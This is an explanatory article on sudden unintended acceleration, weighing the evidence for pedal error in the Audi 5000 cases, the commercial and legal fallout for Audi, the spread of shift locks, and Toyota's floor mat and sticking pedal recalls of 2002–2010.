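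A common objection to the wrong-pedal explanation is that rates differ between models. The electrical engineer Anderson argues in *Frequency of sudden unintended acceleration incidents and alleged examples* that if drivers cause these events, cars of every make and age should have roughly the same rate. That would follow only if the mistake were equally easy to make in every car, but manual and automatic cars differ in this, and pedal layout and engine power vary too. Anderson is right, though, that differences this large must have something to do with the car. Pollard and Sussman also wrote that vehicle design strongly influences how often drivers make such errors, so driver error and the car's design can both contribute to the same event.

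### Testing the shift-lock evidence

The shift lock provided the closest thing to an experiment. From September 1986 to November 1988, Audis with the lock had complaint rates about 60 percent lower than those without it, even though the lock does not repair anything in the engine or brakes.

However, nobody had assigned the locks at random. Owners had to bring their cars to a dealer, and those who did may have been more careful drivers, or more frightened ones. The team also counted complaints from cars of unknown status in the group without locks, which would exaggerate the difference if some of those cars had locks. From February 1987, dealers were also replacing faulty idle parts.

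Reinhart had better data. In December 1987 NHTSA sent a questionnaire to about 100,000 Audi owners, and the manufacturer supplied the date each car in a reported incident received its lock. Most of the cars had been driven for months without a lock and then for months with one, so the result depends less on which owners chose the retrofit. Cars without locks had 2.8 times the accident rate of cars with them, close to the earlier figure, though owners who believed the lock had cured the problem may still have been slower to blame the car. Reinhart also found that accidents had already declined markedly by February 1987, when the idle recalls had barely begun.

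By then other manufacturers were fitting locks in the factory, so owners no longer decided whether to have one. The table shows accidents per 100,000 automatic cars sold, from complaints NHTSA had received by the end of March 1993. Older cars had been on the road longer, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Model year | Without a shift lock | With a shift lock |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 8.4 | 6.6 |
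| 1989 | 6.0 | 3.7 |
| 1990 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| 1991 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| 1992 | 2.1 | 0.5 |

Models with and without locks differed in other ways too, so the strongest evidence for the locks is the kind of accident that became rarer. For the 1991 and 1992 models, Reinhart sorted the reports by what the driver had just done with the gear lever. In models without locks, 64 of 91 accidents began as the driver shifted out of Park, compared with eight of 40 in models with locks. Per car sold, these accidents were less than a tenth as common in models with locks, while other accidents were only about a third less common. Differences between owners or models are unlikely to explain a drop so concentrated in the one maneuver that the lock controls.

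This is strong evidence against drivers' claims that their foot was already on the brake when they shifted. It is weaker evidence of where the foot was instead. In a study that Reinhart cited, 35 percent of 216 people observed in their own cars had no foot on the brake as they left Park. If one of those cars had a fast idle, it would lurch without anyone touching the accelerator, and the lock would prevent that accident too. But such a lurch can't account for a car at full power, and in those accidents the driver's foot was most likely on the accelerator.

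### Why an honest driver misremembers

Drivers were often certain they had not pressed the wrong pedal, and the investigators had no reason to think most of them were lying. Pollard and Sussman listed five explanations from psychologists for how a sober, honest driver could reach that belief.

Several things could explain why drivers believed they had pressed the brake. In a small proportion of cases they were right. A malfunction had opened the throttle, and the driver had braked correctly but mistaken a longer stop for brake failure. Other drivers may have covered both pedals with one foot, which feels like pressing the brake. A driver in an out-of-control car also has too much to do, and the brain may stop checking whether the muscles have carried out an order. The driver then remembers deciding to brake but not what the foot did. In a small number of crashes, a head injury could have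 erased the memory, and people tend to fill such gaps with what they normally do. Some drivers might also unconsciously alter the memory to protect their self-respect.

Nobody tested these ideas for the report. The suggestion about self-respect is the weakest, since a driver's denial would seem to support it whatever had happened. The explanation from attention has more support, and Richard Schmidt, a psychologist who studied how people control their movements, developed it further in a 1989 review. He asked how a driver could choose the brake and still hit the accelerator. In his 2010 newspaper article *Braking Bad*, he compared the driver to a basketball player who makes 90 percent of his free throws and still sometimes misses. The player aims correctly each time, but nerves and muscles never carry out a movement exactly the same way twice. A driver who has just got in and is sitting slightly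 askew is more likely to miss the brake.

On this account the driver correctly decided to brake, so has no mistake to remember. When the car moves, the driver presses harder on what seems to be the brake, which makes the car go faster, and the driver presses harder still. Few people in that state think of shifting to neutral or turning off the ignition. Human Kinetics' textbook extract *The Farmers' Market* reports that Schmidt's review also found these drivers often had less experience than usual with the car.

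Schmidt and Young (2010), in *Cars gone wild*, looked for pedal errors in more than a million police accident reports from North Carolina. They found 3,740 crashes between 1979 and 1995 that the reports clearly attributed to the wrong pedal, most of them in ordinary driving. By their classification, few of the drivers were in a hurry, so drivers can make the mistake without being startled. Only 39 of the crashes matched NHTSA's 1989 definition of sudden acceleration, and none of those drivers admitted an error.

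Schmidt and Young suggested that pedal errors might explain all unintended acceleration, with no vehicle defects. Their data can't support that, because their search method picked out drivers who recognized the mistake, so it can't show what the 39 others did. NHTSA's recalls for stuck throttles also contradict the claim. Both researchers had conflicts of interest, although the paper declared none. The Los Angeles Times described Schmidt as an auto industry consultant, in a passage quoted in CEI's *Psychology behind denying driver error with sudden acceleration*, and Young worked for the consulting firm Exponent. The journal accepted the paper the day after receiving it.

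Better evidence comes from crashes where investigators did not have to rely on the driver's memory of braking. In April 1992 a double-parked car in New York accelerated for about 120 meters, hit the curb of Washington Square Park at over 80 km/h and killed five people. The elderly driver said she had been pushing the brake. Witnesses told investigators that the brake lights never came on. The lights worked normally after the crash.

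### Canada and Japan

Canada and Japan also investigated. Transport Canada reported in December 1988 that driver error caused the phenomenon. Its investigators had inspected cars, interviewed drivers at length, tested some control systems exhaustively and reviewed similar studies from other countries, so the Canadian and American findings are not entirely independent. Japan's Ministry of Transport reported in April 1989 that it had found no common mechanical cause. Reinhart says the Japanese also blamed drivers, but the summary in the Federal Register is narrower, and finding no shared mechanical cause does not show that drivers pressed the wrong pedal.

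Transport Canada later checked its conclusion with event data recorders. Lehouillier, Holmes and German (2013), in *The Use of Event Data Recorders in the Analysis of Unintended Acceleration*, examined 22 complaints with usable recorder data from a two-year period. Most of the drivers insisted they had braked and had not touched the accelerator, but the recorders showed the opposite. One woman said her Toyota Yaris surged in a parking lot as she pressed the brake, and accelerated even more when she pressed harder. The recorder had stored two presses of the accelerator and no braking. Another driver, entering a garage, let go of the accelerator and braked, then released the brake, floored the accelerator and hit the back wall.

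Inspectors found no electrical or mechanical fault in any of the 22 cars, but in one a floor mat had probably held the accelerator down. Because these were modern cars and the sample included only crashes with readable data, the findings can't establish what happened in any particular Audi, but they show that drivers commonly give sincere, detailed and mistaken accounts of braking.

### How publicity changes the count

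Most defects leave a broken part, so an investigator can check whether a complaint is real. When a sudden acceleration leaves no physical evidence, the driver decides whether to blame the car, and news coverage can affect that decision. Pollard and Sussman found that peaks in Audi complaints coincided with network television coverage of the problem. They also cited survey research in which people who believed a manufacturer had covered up a defect were twice as likely to complain.

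The number of complaints is the number of events multiplied by the share that drivers report. Suppose drivers of some model press the wrong pedal 1,000 times a year. Most notice the mistake, feel foolish and tell nobody, but 2 percent complain to the government, which receives 20 complaints. Then a television program reports a mysterious fault in the car. Drivers who would have blamed themselves now wonder whether the car was at fault, and drivers who already blamed the car learn where to complain. If the share rises to 20 percent, the government receives 200 complaints, ten times as many, with no change in the cars or in how people drive them.

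These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. If 50 of the 1,000 events were real throttle failures, the same program would bring those to light too, and an investigator could not tell from the total which complaints they were. A sudden rise in complaints therefore doesn't prove there is a defect, but there may still be one even when the rise follows a broadcast.

Publicity can't explain all the complaints about the Audi, because owners were complaining years before the "60 Minutes" report. But it does undermine comparisons between models, especially when one has been featured on television. Buyers of expensive cars also tend to be wealthier and better educated, and wealthier, better-educated people complain more. Publicity drove up complaints again in 2009. Transport Canada had received an average of 29 complaints of unintended acceleration a year until news of a fatal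 Lexus crash in California caused an abrupt spike.

### Belt's rebuttal

In October 2025 Belt argued that the 1989 conclusion was wrong because the report's own engine data explain why the brakes felt weak. In his account, the engine runs at 2,000 rpm or more when the idle valve opens fully, and braking slows it. In that range, an engine fed only by the idle valve produces more turning force as it slows, because each revolution gets more of the limited air. The extra force works against the brakes, so the driver feels the car failing to slow properly, or even speeding up. The brakes are sound and test normally the next day. On this view the driver was braking all along, and the wrong-pedal explanation is unnecessary.

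Belt has a point about the size of the fault. The 1989 report's summary stresses acceleration lasting less than two seconds, but the technical appendices he quotes describe a car that kept gaining speed, eventually reaching 40 to 50 mph if nobody braked. The turning force also rises as the engine slows.

The idle valve alone cannot give more turning force than a fully open throttle, which admits at least as much air at any engine speed. The Ohio tests at full throttle were therefore at least as hard on the brakes as anything in Belt's account. The 1984 Audi, still at full throttle, stopped from 14.5 mph in 15.1 feet with 60 pounds on the pedal, compared with 13.7 feet when the testers closed the throttle. The 1982 car stopped slightly sooner with the throttle open, so differences of this size are within the scatter of the tests. The Audi's hydraulic brake booster builds pressure faster when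 the engine races, so it did not lose its assistance as a vacuum system does.

Drivers normally press the brake with far less than 60 pounds of force, and a booster that has lost its pressure while the car was parked needs a few seconds to recover after the engine starts. During those seconds, a surging Audi might well have moved despite light braking. Belt's account could therefore explain some short lurches in tight spaces, but it doesn't explain how a car could keep gathering speed while the driver pushed the brake as hard as possible.

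Belt goes further and says his mechanism proves the drivers were braking, since only the brakes could have slowed the engine. But he has no record that the engines slowed. He assumes the braking to explain the sensation, then uses the sensation as proof of the braking. He also mentions a few drivers and passengers who say they saw the foot on the brake. Their reports deserve attention, but he gives no way to check them. He is right that Pollard and Sussman inferred that drivers pressed the wrong pedal and never observed it in a crash.

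The shift lock is the hardest fact for him, because on his account it should have made no difference to the accident rate.

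## What the scare did to Audi's sales and to car design

By the time Pollard and Sussman published their findings in early 1989, Audi had lost more than two thirds of its American sales. The most complete record of those sales is an enthusiast's web page, *Audi Retail Sales Volume United States, 1970*, whose compiler credits Audi of America but had no original documents to check. Press reports from the time are consistent with it. In December 1986, for example, an Audi spokesman said the company would be lucky to sell 60,000 cars that year, and the page lists 59,798.

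| Year | All Audis | The 5000 and its successors, the 100 and 200 | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 71,206 | 46,318 | 24,888 |
| 1985 | 74,061 | 48,057 | 26,004 |
| 1986 | 59,798 | 40,515 | 19,283 |
| 1987 | 41,322 | 26,042 | 15,280 |
| 1988 | 22,943 | 10,562 | 12,381 |
| 1989 | 21,283 | 10,856 | 10,427 |
| 1990 | 21,106 | 10,541 | 10,565 |
| 1991 | 12,283 | 8,291 | 3,992 |

Audi's sales began to fall before "60 Minutes" covered the story. Wathen says that they dropped in the summer of 1986, after television reports of the Plainview meeting, and that New York parking garages put up signs refusing Audi 5000s. The "60 Minutes" broadcast in November made the decline much worse. In February 1987 Audi sold 58 percent fewer cars than a year earlier.

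Used Audis lost value too. In December 1986, according to the Post's report in the Los Angeles Times, owners were trading in mint-condition 1985 5000s at some Washington dealers for as little as $7,500, about half what the cars had fetched before the bad news. By the next spring, Wathen writes, a 1986 model brought $11,000, half its value a year earlier, and a 1984 model only $2,000. These were probably the worst cases that dealers and campaigners knew of, and neither source gives an average. Still, people whose Audis had never surged could lose thousands of dollars because others were afraid of the cars.

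### Discounts, new names and an apology of sorts

Audi first tried offering owners money. The Los Angeles Times' *Audi offered some owners a $5,000 incentive* (1987) reported that the 150,000 owners of 1984–86 Audi 5000s could each get a $5,000 certificate toward a 1987 Audi if they used it by the end of June. An owner whose trade-in had lost $7,500 in value could recover two thirds of that loss this way.

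Audi dropped the 5000 name in 1988 and sold the car as the 100 and the 200, as it already did in Europe. The new models looked almost identical to the old ones, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Audi is looking to two new models to halt sales slide*, though Audi counted more than 1,400 changes. Buyers also got free maintenance and repairs for three years or 50,000 miles, and Audi tied the cars' trade-in values to those of Mercedes, Saab and Cadillac. Richard Mugg, Audi's chief American executive, predicted sales of about 50,000 a year by the 1992 model year, but Audi sold only 14,756 cars in 1992.

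Audi also tried to take back the accusation against its customers. On a publicity tour for the shift lock, the general sales manager, James Wolter, told reporters that if Audi could recall anything, it would be the words "driver error". But Audi repeatedly blamed drivers, although The Truth About Cars' *The Audi 5000 Intended Unintended Acceleration Debacle* (2010) says that it did not do so even after the 1989 report. In July 1988, after losing a jury verdict, Audi blamed "pedal confusion by the operators", the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported. Officials still insisted on driver error at the launch of the 100 and 200 that summer. A year later Audi ran an advertisement headed "Case Closed". Hely's *Audi Runaway Problem* (1989), an article in the magazine Trial, used the company's advertisements as an example of carmakers using public relations to avoid responsibility.

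Audi could hardly have kept to Wolter's line, because its sales staff needed customers to forget the insult while its lawyers needed juries to believe that drivers had pressed the wrong pedal. When Toyota faced its own scare, an unnamed Audi executive advised it to "learn as much as possible and show you understand immediately", according to the Australian trade publication GoAuto (2010).

### How much of the fall the scare caused

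Audi's annual U.S. sales fell from a peak of about 74,000 cars to a low of about 12,000 over six years. Audi had other troubles in those years besides the scare, including the exchange rate, unreliable cars and new Japanese competitors. People retelling the story usually quote just the two sales figures, which makes the whole decline look like the result of one television program.

The model figures give a rough way to separate the scare's effect from other causes. Between 1985 and 1988, sales of the 5000 and its successors fell by 78 percent, while sales of Audi's other models fell by 52 percent. A weak dollar or a bad reputation for quality should have hurt every Audi, so the difference between the declines is a cautious estimate of what the scare did. It is probably too low, because buyers who feared the 5000 avoided other Audis too, as a Maryland sales manager complained to the Post in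 1986. On the other hand, Audi replaced its compact cars in 1988, and the new models may have propped up sales outside the 5000 line, which would make the estimate too high.

The exchange rate is another possible explanation for the fall in sales, since the dollar lost roughly half its value against the German mark between early 1985 and the end of 1987. Old Motors' *Reversal of Fortune*, a hobbyist's history, lists exchange rates among the problems facing all expensive European imports at the time. But American buyers saw only part of the change. Wathen gives the 5000's price as $23,000 in May 1987, and the cheapest 100 cost $24,980 in August 1988. A rise of about 9 percent can't explain the line's 59 percent fall in sales between 1987 and 1988. The weak dollar more likely hurt Audi's profits, and so its ability to pay for discounts.

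Poor reliability is harder to dismiss as a cause. WardsAuto lists transmission, electronics, head gasket and brake cylinder failures in one early-1980s Audi, which belonged to the writer's wife, and says that some company officials privately admitted that poor quality had left Audi vulnerable to the accusations. But poor quality doesn't explain the timing, since Audi had its best years in 1984 and 1985 with cars that had these same faults. It may well explain why frustrated owners believed the accusations and why so few bought another Audi.

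Lexus and Infiniti, the luxury brands of Toyota and Nissan, arrived in 1989. More than four fifths of the drop in Audi's sales from their 1985 peak to their 1991 low had happened by the end of 1988, so the new brands can't have caused most of it. They could have contributed to the last sharp drop, in 1991, which also coincided with a recession. Models other than the 100 and 200 accounted for about three quarters of that year's decline. Sales of the V8, Audi's most expensive sedan, fell from 1,934 to 527.

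The scare was therefore probably the main cause of the collapse up to 1988 and a minor cause of the drop in 1991. The government's findings did not bring buyers back. Sales of the 100 and 200 held steady at 10,500 to 10,900 a year from 1988 to 1990. One reason may be that even buyers who trusted the engineers had to think about resale, since a used Audi would be hard to sell while other people were afraid of the cars. Rumors that Volkswagen would withdraw Audi from the United States, which it did consider, gave buyers another reason to stay away. Audi did not sell 60,000 cars a year there again until 1999.

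### From the surge to the pedals to the resale price

Owners who said their cars had surged had to show a jury the cause, and nobody could produce a faulty part. Pedal design was an easier claim. A plaintiff could accept that her foot had been on the accelerator and argue that Audi had made that mistake more likely by putting the pedals too close together, so evidence of a pedal error would support her case. Huber complains that lawyers for the Audi Victims Network "brazenly" said the government study had strengthened their clients' claims. The lawyers had a point about pedal design, since Pollard and Sussman had found an unconfirmed link between pedal layout and complaint rates.

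A California jury found against Audi on a pedal theory in July 1988, after the plaintiff's lawyers had abandoned their claim of sudden acceleration. The American study came out the following year, so lawyers did not first turn to pedal suits after investigators had cleared the car, as the law firm Alston & Bird (2015) describes. According to Huber, trial judges in New Jersey and New York overturned pedal verdicts against Audi, but an appeals court restored the New Jersey verdict and Audi settled the New York case. A federal court in Pennsylvania ruled for Audi without a trial. By late 1989 the company was reportedly defending more than 140 suits.

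Audi had a serious engineering defense, because pedals that are close together let a driver move from accelerator to brake faster in an emergency. Reinhart's 1994 paper for NHTSA describes how hard it is to improve on any layout. In a simulator at Virginia Polytechnic Institute, drivers made the most pedal errors with the layout of a car whose brake pedal stood well above the accelerator, although that car had fewer sudden acceleration accidents than average on the road. In most of these errors, the driver's foot scuffed the underside of the brake pedal, which lengthens the stopping distance but does not make the car surge. A higher brake pedal may therefore prevent a few driveway crashes but slow braking for everyone, a tradeoff that a jury does not see when it hears one plaintiff's case about a driveway crash.

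The third kind of suit did not require an accident. In March 1987 three groups of owners sued in Illinois over the value their cars had lost. In May 1988 the two sides agreed on a settlement covering 390,000 current and former owners. The Los Angeles Times' *Audi Plans to Settle Suit Over Cars* (1988) reported that owners would get between $300 and $2,000 if they bought a new Audi by mid-1991, that Audi would admit no liability, and that the owners' lawyers conceded they could not prove a defect. Audi's spokesman called it a victory. Mark Steinbach, a lawyer for the Audi Victims Network, said that Audi was using the court "as part of a marketing program". In August a new judge vacated the order approving the deal.

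The suit then went on for 26 years. In 1997 the Illinois Appellate Court rejected the owners' warranty claims, because buyers must tell the seller about trouble with their own car, and filing a lawsuit counts as notice only if someone has been injured. It allowed a consumer-fraud claim that Audi had hidden a known problem, but only for people who bought their cars before Audi's press releases acknowledged it. In the release announcing the shift-lock recall, an Audi executive had said the number of incidents was "too high". That admission limited Audi's liability, because the company could not be concealing a problem it had announced.

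The Illinois Appellate Court's *Perona v. Volkswagen of America, Inc.* (2014) describes how the rest of the case failed. In 2005 the owners withdrew their claims about the gearshift linkage and the cruise control, leaving those about the pedals and the shift lock. In 2009 a judge limited the class to people in Illinois who had bought 1984–86 cars new. The owners then tried to revive the cruise control claim through their engineering expert, Samuel Sero, who believed electromagnetic interference could make the cruise control open the throttle. Sero admitted that he had never examined an Audi 5000 or tested one for the fault. A second expert, William Berg, said no reliable data showed drivers flooring the wrong pedal until they crashed, but the judge found that he had ignored published studies showing this.

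The judge excluded both experts' testimony in 2013 and ruled for Audi. On appeal, the owners argued that they had to prove only that the cars tended to surge, not why. They lost in December 2014, mainly because they had spent decades alleging specific defects and could not support any of them. No court decided how much of the lost resale value Audi was responsible for. If the cars were sound, the loss came from other people's fear, and the owners could not sue anyone for that under consumer-fraud law.

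### The shift lock becomes standard

Audi invented the shift lock for one troubled model, and its 1987 cars were the first in the United States to come with it from the factory. Other companies also started with their most troubled models. Reinhart found that the few 1988 models with locks were those that had drawn the most complaints and had been under NHTSA investigation. In December 1987 Japan's carmakers agreed to phase in locks on all automatics they made for their home market. Toyota put them in its 1988 Corollas, Ford followed with some 1990 models and General Motors with some 1991 models. The share of automatic cars sold in the United States with locks rose from 1.4 percent for the 1988 model year to 30 percent for 1990 and 79 percent for 1992.

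Congress made the lock compulsory much later, for a different reason. The Cameron Gulbransen Kids Transportation Safety Act, which became law in February 2008, required new passenger vehicles with a Park position to have the lock from September 2010. The act aimed to protect children from cars that back over them or roll away. A car can roll away when a child pulls the lever out of Park.

Carmakers could adopt the shift lock without settling the argument over the cause, because having a foot already on the brake helps under almost every explanation. That foot is unlikely to be on the accelerator, and it is ready to stop the car if a fast idle makes it lurch. Firm braking also holds the car if the accelerator pedal is trapped or the cruise control is faulty. The exception is when the brakes fail at the same moment, as many owners believed theirs had.

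The lock also corrects a habit that drivers do not know they have. Reinhart describes a manufacturer that secretly filmed drivers' feet. Many who said, and believed, that they had braked before shifting had begun to move the lever while their foot was still on its way to the brake. If the foot then landed on the accelerator, they had no warning until the car surged. Reinhart considered teaching drivers to treat a surge as a sign that they might be on the wrong pedal, but most had learned to drive many years earlier and would never get to practice the response, whereas the lock works without any training.

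The lock does nothing once the car is in gear, and most of the accidents Reinhart still found in models with locks began with the car already in Drive.

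## Toyota, 2002–2010: real pedal defects and public alarm

Toyota gave the Camry an electronic throttle for the 2002 model year, and by 2006 all its cars had one. In June 2004 Scott Yon, an investigator at NHTSA, e-mailed Toyota a chart showing that Camrys with electronic throttles had drawn over 400 percent more complaints about "vehicle speed" than Camrys with cables. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce (2010) cited the chart as a warning in a letter to James Lentz, who ran Toyota's American sales company, and said Toyota had failed to follow up on it.

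The chart is weaker evidence than it seems. NHTSA opened an investigation of these Camrys in March 2004 and attributed that month's spike in complaints to news coverage. The National Academies committee also sampled the complaints and found that some labeled "vehicle speed" had nothing to do with acceleration. But the complaints began before the publicity. In late 2003, a NHTSA engineer had already picked out 38 that might involve the new throttle.

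### Inquiries that found no electronic fault

From 2003 to 2009, NHTSA opened eight inquiries into unintended acceleration in Toyotas. Drivers' petitions prompted six, one of them together with the agency's own analysis, and none of the six led to a recall. The agency started the other two after noticing patterns in its own data, and both led to recalls of parts that could trap the accelerator.

The 2004 case was the only full investigation of the electronic throttle. It began with 37 complaints. Three weeks later Yon wrote a memo limiting the investigation to incidents in which the engine sped up by itself or failed to slow down, on the assumption that the driver could always stop the car by braking. He excluded "longer duration events" in which the brakes reportedly had no effect. According to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce (2010), which obtained NHTSA's files, the memo removed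 27 of the 37 complaints.

Yon was applying NHTSA's rule, taken from the 1989 study, that a surge with simultaneous brake failure points to pedal misapplication. Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood defended this approach before Congress, arguing that screening out events that driver error could explain made it easier for investigators to find a defect in the car if there was one (LaHood 2010, *Toyota Gas Pedals*).

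That makes sense for a car that lunges across a parking lot. On a highway, though, a driver who pumps the brake at wide-open throttle can lose most of the braking power even if nothing else is wrong with the car. NHTSA staff told the House committee in 2010 that they had not seen long highway events in 2004, but the committee found one among the 27 complaints the staff had set aside. The owner of a 2003 Camry had swerved to avoid another car at about 60 mph, and his car sped up, crossed three lanes and hit the median. He wrote that he looked down and saw his foot "squarely on the brake pedal", and that the car kept pushing forward until he turned off the ignition. A driver in a sudden swerve could well hit the wrong pedal, but few drivers report looking down to check. Under the investigation's new limits, NHTSA had no reason to pursue his case.

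A fatal crash in Evansville, Indiana, also went unexplained. A 2003 Camry left a parking lot, grazed another vehicle and drove into a building. The driver, who later died, said the car had surged, and according to a complaint to NHTSA, ambulance crews found both feet jammed on the brake. The crash began in a parking lot, which suggests a pedal error, and the driver's feet may have been elsewhere before the collision. Yon knew about the complaint and discussed it with Toyota, but the committee found no mention of it in the official file.

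NHTSA closed the case in July 2004 without finding a defect. Yon had told Toyota that he was "not very knowledgeable" about the throttle system, and the committee saw no sign that he or his colleagues had consulted independent electronics experts. Both Toyota officials who dealt with the agency, Christopher Santucci and Christopher Tinto, had once worked there. NHTSA replied in 2011 that its staff had learned the system in detail from Toyota's engineers and had found no failed part or trouble code in the cars they inspected. It also said that the engineer who did the first evaluation had a graduate degree in electrical engineering. Its officials had told the committee in 2010 that the agency employed no electrical engineers, so this engineer had presumably left or held some other post.

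Petitions followed in 2005, 2006, 2008 and 2009. All four petitioners cited the number of complaints as evidence of an electronic fault. NHTSA interviewed hundreds of drivers, inspected each petitioner's car and had a supplier take apart a suspect component. It denied every petition. News of each petition brought in more complaints, which the next petitioner could cite.

Allan Kam, a NHTSA enforcement lawyer who retired in 2000 after 25 years, blamed the 1989 study for an "institutional bias" among defect investigators against drivers who reported sudden acceleration. He said the investigators "regarded it as the gold standard." ProPublica, citing the Bloomberg article that quoted him, reported that these investigations averaged 221 days before 1990, 196 days in the 1990s and 161 days in the following decade. They may have become shorter because investigators who have seen many similar cases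 work faster. Kam left before the first Toyota petition, so he could describe the agency's attitude but not its decisions on Toyota.

According to a Toyota memo about a demonstration for NHTSA in June 2004, an investigator, Bob Young, thought most of the complaints came from drivers who had pressed both pedals. He also remarked that this was very hard to do in a Camry because its pedals are so far apart. He seems to have kept his explanation despite his own test, but Toyota's staff wrote the memo and had an interest in that conclusion.

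### The trapped accelerator

In March 2007 NHTSA opened an inquiry into the Lexus ES 350, a sedan from Toyota's luxury brand, because five owners had reported that the engine stayed at full power after they pressed the accelerator hard on purpose and then lifted their feet. Some drivers kept going for several minutes and several miles before they could stop.

Investigators found thick rubber all-weather floor mats, a Toyota accessory, in these cars. Many owners had laid them on top of the carpeted mats. The hooks in the floor were too short to hold two mats, so the rubber mat could slide forward. When the driver floored the accelerator, the pedal's lower edge caught in a groove behind the mat's raised lip and stayed there. The electronic throttle did not cause the problem. Its sensors correctly detected a pedal pressed to the floor, and the engine responded as it should.

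The car's design then made it hard to stop. Besides losing brake assistance, drivers of the ES 350 had a start button instead of a key. A press of a second or less turned the engine off when the car was parked, but drivers had to hold the button for three seconds when it was moving. The gear lever moved through a zigzag slot, and some panicked drivers could not find neutral.

NHTSA wrote to more than 1,800 owners of the 2007 model, and about 600 replied. Ten percent of the respondents reported unintended acceleration, and 6 percent said the mat sometimes interfered with the pedal. Owners who had had trouble were more likely to answer, so the true rates were probably lower, but the problem was still common enough to be worth looking for. In August 2007 Santucci told colleagues that when he explained to NHTSA staff why he was visiting, they "either laughed or rolled their eyes in disbelief"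 at the idea of a dangerous floor mat.

By then a trapped pedal had apparently caused a fatal crash in a Camry. In September Toyota recalled the mats in 55,000 Camrys and Lexus cars and replaced them with mats shaped to be less likely to catch the pedal. NHTSA had asked for the recall even though it thought owners had installed the mats wrongly. Stacking two mats was the owner's mistake, but a carmaker should expect it, and the groove in Toyota's mat made it dangerous. Too few owners responded. After another driver was seriously injured in a car that still had the old mat, Toyota wrote to owners again in January 2009.

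### The Saylor crash

On August 28, 2009, Mark Saylor, an off-duty California Highway Patrol officer, was driving his wife, daughter and brother-in-law to his daughter's soccer activity. A dealer in El Cajon, near San Diego, had lent him the car, a Lexus ES 350, while servicing his own Lexus. On a freeway the car reached more than 100 mph. His brother-in-law called 911 and said, "There's no brakes." At an intersection in Santee, the Lexus hit a Ford Explorer, flew into an embankment and burned. All four people in the Lexus died. Broadcasters played the recording of the call, according to Toyota's company history, *Recommitment to Quality*.

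Saylor was unlikely to have been at fault, since he had 19 years on the force and training in high-speed driving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toyota's runaway-car worries may not stop at floor mats*. The wreckage was also evidence against a pedal error. Federal inspectors found that the rubber mat belonged to a larger Lexus, the RX 400h, and that neither retaining clip held it. Heat had bonded the lower edge of the accelerator to the mat. The brake discs were rough, discolored and heavily coated with pad material, which is consistent with long braking against full power. The Los Angeles Times' *Fatal Toyota crash detailed* also reported that the accelerator's lever had no hinge below its main pivot, so it could not fold away from an obstruction, and that nothing on the dashboard explained that the driver had to hold the ignition button for three seconds to shut off the engine.

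The fire after the crash melted the pedal and mat together, which shows where they were at the end but not when they first touched. The best evidence comes from three days before the crash, when Frank Bernard borrowed the same car and the mat jammed its accelerator. The car reached 80 to 85 mph before he freed the pedal. He told a receptionist at the dealership, who at first said she did not remember this. She later said she had passed the warning to a colleague, who could not recall it.

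NHTSA concluded that the mat had trapped the pedal, and wrote that the San Diego County Sheriff's Department agreed. The sheriff's investigators had been more careful. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Report inconclusive on floor mat's role in fatal Toyota crash*, they wrote that the mat "may have caused" the acceleration and that damage to the car prevented them from checking for electrical, mechanical or computer faults. They had also failed to read the event data recorder. The mat is still by far the most likely cause, since it explains the pedal, the brakes and Bernard's experience together. If an electronic fault was the cause, it happened by coincidence in a car whose mat had trapped the accelerator that same week.

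Toyota suggested that the dealer had installed the wrong mat, and the dealer's vice president denied that his staff would do so. Whoever was at fault, the crash persuaded NHTSA that warnings about mats were not enough, because even a Toyota dealer could install the wrong one, and that the accelerator itself needed to change.

### The accelerator that stuck

The second defect was inside the pedal assembly, which CTS Corporation of Elkhart, Indiana, made for Toyota. With wear, or in certain environmental conditions, two parts rubbed together so hard that the pedal became stiff to press and slow to return. At worst, it stayed where the driver's foot had left it. Again the electronic signal was accurate, because the pedal was still down.

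A pedal gets trapped when the driver deliberately presses it all the way down, so the engine stays at full power. A sticking pedal usually stays partly pressed after gentler driving, and the brakes can then easily control the car. LaHood told Congress in February 2010 that NHTSA knew of no injury or death definitively linked to sticking pedals. He mentioned one long high-speed event in New Jersey in which a CTS pedal had apparently stuck and the driver had managed to get the car to a dealer. A year later the agency had found only one complaint in its files that it believed described a sticking pedal, though it thought others might.

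The sticking pedal was therefore a real defect, but it harmed few people, if any. Toyota nevertheless hid what it knew about its pedals, as it later admitted in a settlement with prosecutors.

### Recalls, a halt in sales and seven hearings

| Date | US vehicles | Fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2007 | 55,000 | All-weather mat can trap the accelerator | New mat |
| 2009 | 2004 Sienna minivans | Loose trim panel can trap the accelerator | New panel |
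| October 2009 | 3.8 million | Shape of the accelerator makes trapping by a mat more likely | Reshaped or new pedal; brake override on cars with start buttons |
| January 21, 2010 | 2.3 million | Friction in the CTS pedal | Altered pedal, then a new design |
| January 27, 2010 | 1.1 million | As in October 2009 | As in October 2009 |

The last three recalls add up to 7.2 million vehicles, and NHTSA cited more than seven million in four months. Many cars had both problems and were counted twice, so the number of owners was considerably smaller.

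On January 26, 2010, Toyota stopped selling and building eight models in the United States, including the Camry and the Corolla. It did not yet have enough redesigned pedals, and stopping the assembly lines let it use the new parts to repair cars already on the road. The halt must have suggested to customers that the danger was widespread, although the pedal defect that prompted it was the less dangerous of the two.

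On February 1 Lentz said on television that Toyota had studied the events and that it was "quite clear" they were caused by mats and sticking pedals. Toyota's own records, which the committee cited in its letter to him, fitted this explanation poorly. In a sample of calls to the company's complaint line, staff had blamed mats or pedals for only 16 percent of the incidents. About 70 percent of the incidents involved cars outside the recent recalls.

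Those figures contradict Lentz's claim, but they aren't evidence of an electronic fault. Pedal misapplication can happen in any car, so most such cases would also fall outside the recalls. Toyota's staff had been telling individual owners for years that driver error was the usual cause. In 2006 one of them wrote to the driver of a Tacoma pickup that had hit four parked cars, "The brakes will always override the accelerator." That was probably true of many parking-lot crashes, but NHTSA's tests on the ES 350 showed it was wrong for a car at highway speed with a trapped pedal.

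Congressional committees held seven hearings in four months. On February 23 Rhonda Smith, a retired social worker from Tennessee, told a subcommittee that her new ES 350 had accelerated past 100 mph as she joined an interstate in October 2006. She said it ran for six miles although she had both feet on the brake and had tried every gear. Her husband testified that an inspector from NHTSA had blamed the floor mat without good reason. The fast merge, the long run and the weak brakes all fit a trapped pedal. But the Smiths said that nothing had been wrong with the mats when her husband reached the car and that the engine had kept surging after the car stopped, and nobody ever reconciled their account with the inspector's.

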